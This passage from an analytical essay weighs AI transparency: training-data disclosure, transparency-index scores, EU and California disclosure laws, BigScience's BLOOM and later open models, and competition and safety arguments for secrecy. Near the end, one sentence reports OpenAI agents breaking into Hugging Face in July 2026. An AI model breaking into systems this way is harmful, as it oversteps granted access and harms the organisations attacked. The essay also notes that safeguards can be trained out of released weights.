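Jernite overstated how well his minimum standard would protect trade secrets. He argued that it would not harm secrets about technical methods and hardware, but Sutskever had called training data itself "technology", and a rival could learn a good deal about how to build a similar model from a list of sources and their sizes. Mitchell's better answer was that companies could show the details to trusted people under a non-disclosure agreement. An auditor could then check licences and look for test questions. A novelist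 who wanted to know whether her book was in the data would still need a search tool, but one that only answered questions about particular texts would reveal much less to competitors than a full list.

Developers can also reply that their system cards already give users the information they need. Many users probably care more about a model's tested risks than about its sources. But *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that companies tend to publish test results without enough detail for others to reproduce them. None of the 13 companies in the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Users who choose a model for its scores need to know that. Disclosure also matters to writers whose work is in the training data, and they may not use the model.

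### How well developers document their models

Openly shared models often fall short of Mitchell's standard too, including those on Hugging Face, her employer's site. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards there and found that developers usually filled in the section on training but often neglected limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub* found training-data information in the card headers of about 30% of model repositories, down from 40% in 2021 and 2022. That figure covers only the machine-readable header, so it excludes data described only in the text.

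Wan's team scored larger companies on 100 transparency indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The researchers had made several indicators stricter and added companies that scored badly, so the drop overstates the change in behaviour. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

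Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave IBM a score of 95, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. OpenAI and Google got no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Companies that release their weights did better on average, but DeepSeek scored only 32 and Alibaba 26. A company can release a model's weights and still disclose very little about its data.

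EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, had attacked the first edition of the Index in 2023, arguing that it measured how well a company documented a commercial product. GPT-4 scored 48%, including half the points for methods and model basics, although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about either. Releasing a model's weights and training data counted for only three points in 100. BLOOM-Z, a version of BLOOM, also lost points for omitting facts that were in its research papers. EleutherAI corrected its score to 85%, though the critics at EleutherAI had ties to the BLOOM-Z project.

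The 2025 edition seems to have fixed the worst of this, since OpenAI no longer gets credit for basic information it withholds. EleutherAI also worried that companies could buy a high score by hiring people to write documents, which remains plausible. Wan and colleagues themselves found that scores depended considerably on how much effort companies put into their reports, so the ranking is less informative than the individual items.

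The 2025 edition assessed OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, as listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). These companies have since released GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4. The scores are evidence of the companies' disclosure habits in 2025, but they don't directly measure what the companies disclosed about the size, data or compute of the newer models.

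### What the law requires, and who gets to see it

The EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013 both require developers to publish a summary of their training data. The EU rules began to apply to new general-purpose models in August 2025, and the Californian law took effect in January 2026. The two laws differ on all the other details that OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report.

| Information | EU AI Act | California's AB 2013 |
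|---|---|---|
| Training data | Public summary, with more detail for regulators on request | Public summary |
| Architecture and number of parameters | For regulators, on request | Not required |
| Training compute | For regulators, on request | Not required |
| Energy use, measured or estimated | For regulators, on request | Not required |

AB 2013 comes fairly close to Jernite's minimum. Developers must describe the sources or owners of their datasets, the rough number of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted, licensed or personal material. But the law requires only a high-level summary, so an individual author might still not know whether their work was used.

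The value of the EU summary depends on its level of detail. Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024), who thanked Jernite for his help, drafted a template to serve people with a legitimate interest in the data while protecting privacy and trade secrets. Under the official template, from July 2025, most developers are to name the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Such a list would probably include a large newspaper's site but not a small blog.

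The EU therefore makes developers record nearly everything the GPT-4 report omitted, but keeps most of it from the public. Regulators can use these records to investigate a company, but Luccioni could not use them to check an energy estimate, nor could an independent researcher use them to compare two models. The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes a wider shift towards private disclosure in recent laws and voluntary commitments, and argues that such disclosure alone cannot create the trust and accountability that public transparency makes possible.

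## BLOOM and the case for open science

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants more than private disclosure to regulators. He told TIME that wider access to AI "creates more counterpowers and fewer risks", because even well-meaning companies seek profit. He made his fullest case in testimony to a US House committee on 22 June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4.

One of his examples was BLOOM, which BigScience had built and documented in public. BLOOM proves that people can build a large model this way, but it is much weaker evidence that OpenAI could have done the same with GPT-4.

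### Delangue's argument

Delangue told the committee that most of the progress in AI had come from open research. His main example was *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper in which Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the T in GPT. He also credited free software for America's lead, and two of the five packages he named were Hugging Face's own.

At a House hearing, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, asked how America could lead if its competitors could copy everything (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Lieu was happy for research to be open, but he could not see how companies would make money if they gave away their models too. The Transformer's history supports both men's positions. Google's openness benefited the whole field, but OpenAI turned the idea into the famous product.

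Delangue next argued that openness lets outsiders examine AI systems and make them safer. *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023) described how University of Maryland researchers had used OPT, a model released by Meta, to study watermarks for AI-generated text. The watermark shifts the probabilities with which a model picks its words, so the researchers needed a model that exposed those probabilities. This is a good argument for releasing weights, but the researchers did not need OPT's training data.

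He also called BLOOM an example of "safer AI thanks to openness", because a Stanford study had rated it the most compliant with the EU's AI Act. In his written testimony, he said that BigScience alone scored above 75%, while Anthropic and two other developers scored below 25%. But the Act was still a draft, and the study mostly scored disclosure. The result shows that BigScience documented BLOOM well, but it doesn't show that BLOOM was safe.

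Finally, Delangue argued that secrecy concentrates power. In *The Hugging Face case for open AI*, an episode of the POLITICO Tech podcast, he said that open models were necessary to stop big technology companies gaining more market power. Shahin Farshchi, an investor who testified beside him, pointed to another cause of concentration. Training the most advanced models was very expensive, and Google and Microsoft were investing in start-ups on condition that they spent the money on the investor's computing services. Delangue seems to have accepted that publishing how a model was trained does not cover the expense of training one, since he also asked Congress to support a national computing resource for researchers.

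At the hearing he said that secrecy slowed the United States down more than China. He returned to this theme in August 2026, complaining that American laboratories were building in silos, while Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*. That share is strong evidence that China leads in open models but poor evidence that it leads in AI overall, because closed models can't be downloaded, and the best models available to the public are still American and closed.

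### How BigScience built BLOOM

BigScience grew out of a collaboration between Hugging Face and French researchers in language technology. GENCI, a French public agency, gave the project time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. BigScience valued the grant at about €3 million. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, including lawyers, philosophers and anthropologists, and hundreds contributed directly, according to *BLOOM*. Participants divided the work among 30 groups and wrote an ethical charter.

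Luccioni, Mitchell and Jernite all worked on BLOOM, so when they criticised OpenAI in 2023, they knew from experience how much work documentation took.

BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3. BigScience trained it on text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, when most large models were trained mainly on English. Before BigScience, EleutherAI was the only non-corporate group outside China developing large language models.

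BigScience published the weights, the code, the training logs and a series of papers, including one on BLOOM's emissions. The engineers also published a diary of crashes and restarts. The main exception was the training data, ROOTS, which BigScience fully documented but only partly released.

BLOOM's licence forbids some uses of the model, such as giving medical advice or publishing its text without saying that a machine wrote it. Anyone who adapts BLOOM has to pass these restrictions on. Delangue presented such licences as a way to enforce a model's intended uses. The restrictions also mean that BLOOM is not open source in the strict sense, since the usual definition does not allow a licence to rule out fields of use.

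### How well BLOOM worked

On HELM, a large set of English tests from Stanford, BLOOM was about as accurate as the original GPT-3, which was then two years old. It trailed newer models, including OpenAI's InstructGPT and Meta's OPT. On SuperGLUE, another set of English tests, it matched or beat OPT when the prompt included one worked example, although both were close to chance on most tasks. BLOOM did better after BigScience trained it further on many tasks written out as instructions.

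BLOOM was too big for the amount of text it learned from. It trained on 366 billion tokens, about two per parameter. In March 2022, the month training began, DeepMind researchers showed that about 20 tokens per parameter would make better use of the same computing power. BigScience responded by adding 25 billion tokens, which made little difference to the ratio. Less than a year later, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most tests after training on a trillion tokens.

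The documentation stayed useful longer than the model did. In 2023 Bloomberg based the design of BloombergGPT, its model for financial text, on BLOOM's architecture, but kept its own model closed. Delangue had hoped for this kind of reuse, though it worried Lieu.

### Fully open models since BLOOM

In a submission to the White House on AI policy, Hugging Face (2025) distinguished "maximally open" models, whose developers publish the training data and process, from "open-weight" models. Releasing only the weights is not open science, because they don't show what data the model was trained on.

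The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, has gone further than BigScience. Since 2024 it has released its OLMo models with their training data, code, logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Researchers can use the checkpoints to find out when a model learned a fact or a skill.

Hugging Face told the White House that OLMo 2 matched OpenAI's o1-mini. Ai2 had claimed only that the largest version beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, which were weaker models. Hugging Face also said that its own OlympicCoder surpassed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 at coding. But it had built OlympicCoder on weights from Alibaba, which had not published the training data. OlympicCoder is a success for open weights, and Hugging Face was wrong to offer it as evidence for open research in general.

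Hugging Face has a better example in SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. It released the model in 2025 along with its training data mix and settings. SmolLM3 is small enough that many people can run it on their own machines and a university could afford to repeat parts of the work.

Apertus is the closest successor to BLOOM. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 40 times as many as BLOOM, in more than 1,000 languages. Its builders also applied websites' opt-outs from AI crawling retroactively, removing pages collected before a site had opted out. Apertus was well behind the best closed models of its day, but it shows that a project like BLOOM could be repeated.

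Data may become a bigger obstacle for such projects than computing power. Hugging Face warned that publishers were selling licences to closed developers for hundreds of millions of dollars, and that good data could soon cost more than the computing for a leading model. Publishers are also unlikely to sell text to a fully open project that will then give it away.

### Whether competition justifies secrecy

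BigScience had no competitive lead or customers to lose. It also worked on a much smaller scale than OpenAI. By an outside estimate, training GPT-4 took about 53 times as many GPU-hours as training BLOOM. No company with a leading model has published everything about it, so nobody knows how much full openness would hurt such a company.

Competitors caught up with GPT-4 despite OpenAI's secrecy about it. In July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4 came out, Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1, whose largest version performed about as well as GPT-4 on many tests.

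But the secrecy may have been worth a lot to OpenAI, since competitors might have caught up sooner if it had published its methods. Meta did not release Llama 3.1's training data, so the model's success does not show that open science can keep up with the leading companies.

Competition is a fair reason for a company to withhold a new model's architecture and training method, but a weaker reason to withhold its total energy use. The reason also expires as a model ages. OpenAI has retired GPT-4, so the details it withheld in 2023 can be of very little use to a competitor now.

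### Whether safety justifies secrecy

Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, testified beside Delangue. He worried that people could misuse the largest models to develop cyber weapons, biological weapons and massive disinformation attacks. Researchers were only beginning to learn how people could do this, so he wanted the government to require safety tests before anyone published such a model and was then "unable to take it back".

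That last point is the best argument against releasing weights. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can restrict the model or switch it off. Once it releases the weights, other people have copies and can train the safeguards out of them.

Delangue replied at the hearing that secrecy would hurt America more than China, which did not answer the worry about weapons. He dealt with misuse better in his written testimony, where he conceded that a fully open system "can attract malicious actors" and proposed controls on access, technical filters and restrictive licences. But one of his examples was the safety filter on the image generator Stable Diffusion, and people who ran that program on their own computers could turn the filter off. A licence is also unlikely to stop someone who is planning a crime.

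The two men disagreed about what the law should regulate. Delangue compared AI to software and wanted rules for particular uses in particular industries. Matheny said nobody may know the dangerous uses of the largest models in advance, so the government should require tests of the models themselves. Matheny was right about general-purpose models. A rule for banks can make a bank's chatbot safer, but it doesn't apply to someone who downloads a model to write malware.

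BLOOM can't settle this dispute because it was far too small. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token:

$$6 \times (1.76 \times 10^{11}) \times (3.66 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.9 \times 10^{23}$$

Matheny suggested that companies should have to report training runs of more than $10^{26}$ operations, about 260 times as many as BLOOM's training took. BigScience's release of BLOOM is therefore no evidence that releasing the models he was worried about would be safe.

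Matheny's same proposal would have had developers tell the government more about their largest training runs, so he was not defending the kind of secrecy in the GPT-4 report. At the hearing, he did not object to developers publishing their energy use or data sources. The risk depends heavily on what a developer discloses.

| Disclosure | What it gives someone who wants to do harm | What it gives a competitor |
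|---|---|---|
| Weights | A working model whose safeguards they can remove | The model itself |
| Training method | Little for an individual, more for a state that can afford to train a model | Possibly months of research |
| Names of data sources | Very little | Hints about what data to collect |
| Number of parameters and training compute | Almost nothing | An idea of the cost and of how far to scale up |
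| Energy use and emissions | Almost nothing | A rough clue to the training compute |

Secrecy about training methods is the hardest to judge. Sutskever argues that powerful AI could do great harm, which is a reason not to help more organisations build it. That could justify secrecy about a method that makes models much more capable, but it is hard to see how it could justify secrecy about electricity use.

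Withholding weights also protects the public less when another developer soon releases the weights of a similar model. This is a reason to prefer Matheny's proposal to leaving the decision to each company, because a testing requirement would apply to both open and closed developers.

After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Delangue told the UN Security Council that closed models had failed to help defend the company and that the danger lay in "asymmetry", according to Goodtech's *Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie* (2026). This is a reason to give defenders capable models they can run themselves, though attackers could download the same models.

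### Hugging Face's commercial interest

Delangue has said publicly that openness is good for business. Quartz quotes him saying in 2021 that a start-up could create "a thousand times more value" with open source than with a proprietary tool. He later listed promoting openness to policymakers as one of the company's big achievements of 2023. Farshchi, who praised the company to the House committee, was a partner at Lux Capital, which had led Hugging Face's latest funding round.

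Investors valued Hugging Face at $2 billion in 2022, and Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion in September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, put the price at about 86 times revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $150 million. Nvidia is mostly paying for future growth, which depends on people continuing to share models.

This interest sometimes shows in the company's evidence. Hugging Face told the White House that $4 billion invested in open systems could generate $8 trillion in value. The figures come from research on open-source software in general. The larger one is an estimate of what companies would spend if each had to replace the existing software for itself, not a forecast of the return on new investment in AI.

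But this interest explains some of the four objections better than others. Hugging Face gains when developers upload weights, even undocumented ones. It gains very little when OpenAI publishes an energy figure, and strict rules on training data would create work for many of the developers who use its site. Its commercial interest is therefore a good reason for scepticism when the company plays down the risks of open weights, but it does little to undermine Luccioni's demand for energy figures or Jernite's for lists of data sources.

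The sale to Nvidia complicates Delangue's argument about concentrated power, since Nvidia sells the chips that most developers need. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's hardware. By 13 November, Jensen Huang had left the leadership of Nvidia while the purchase was still pending. Delangue responded by reaffirming his commitment to open-source AI, but Le Monde Informatique described Nvidia's strategy as uncertain.
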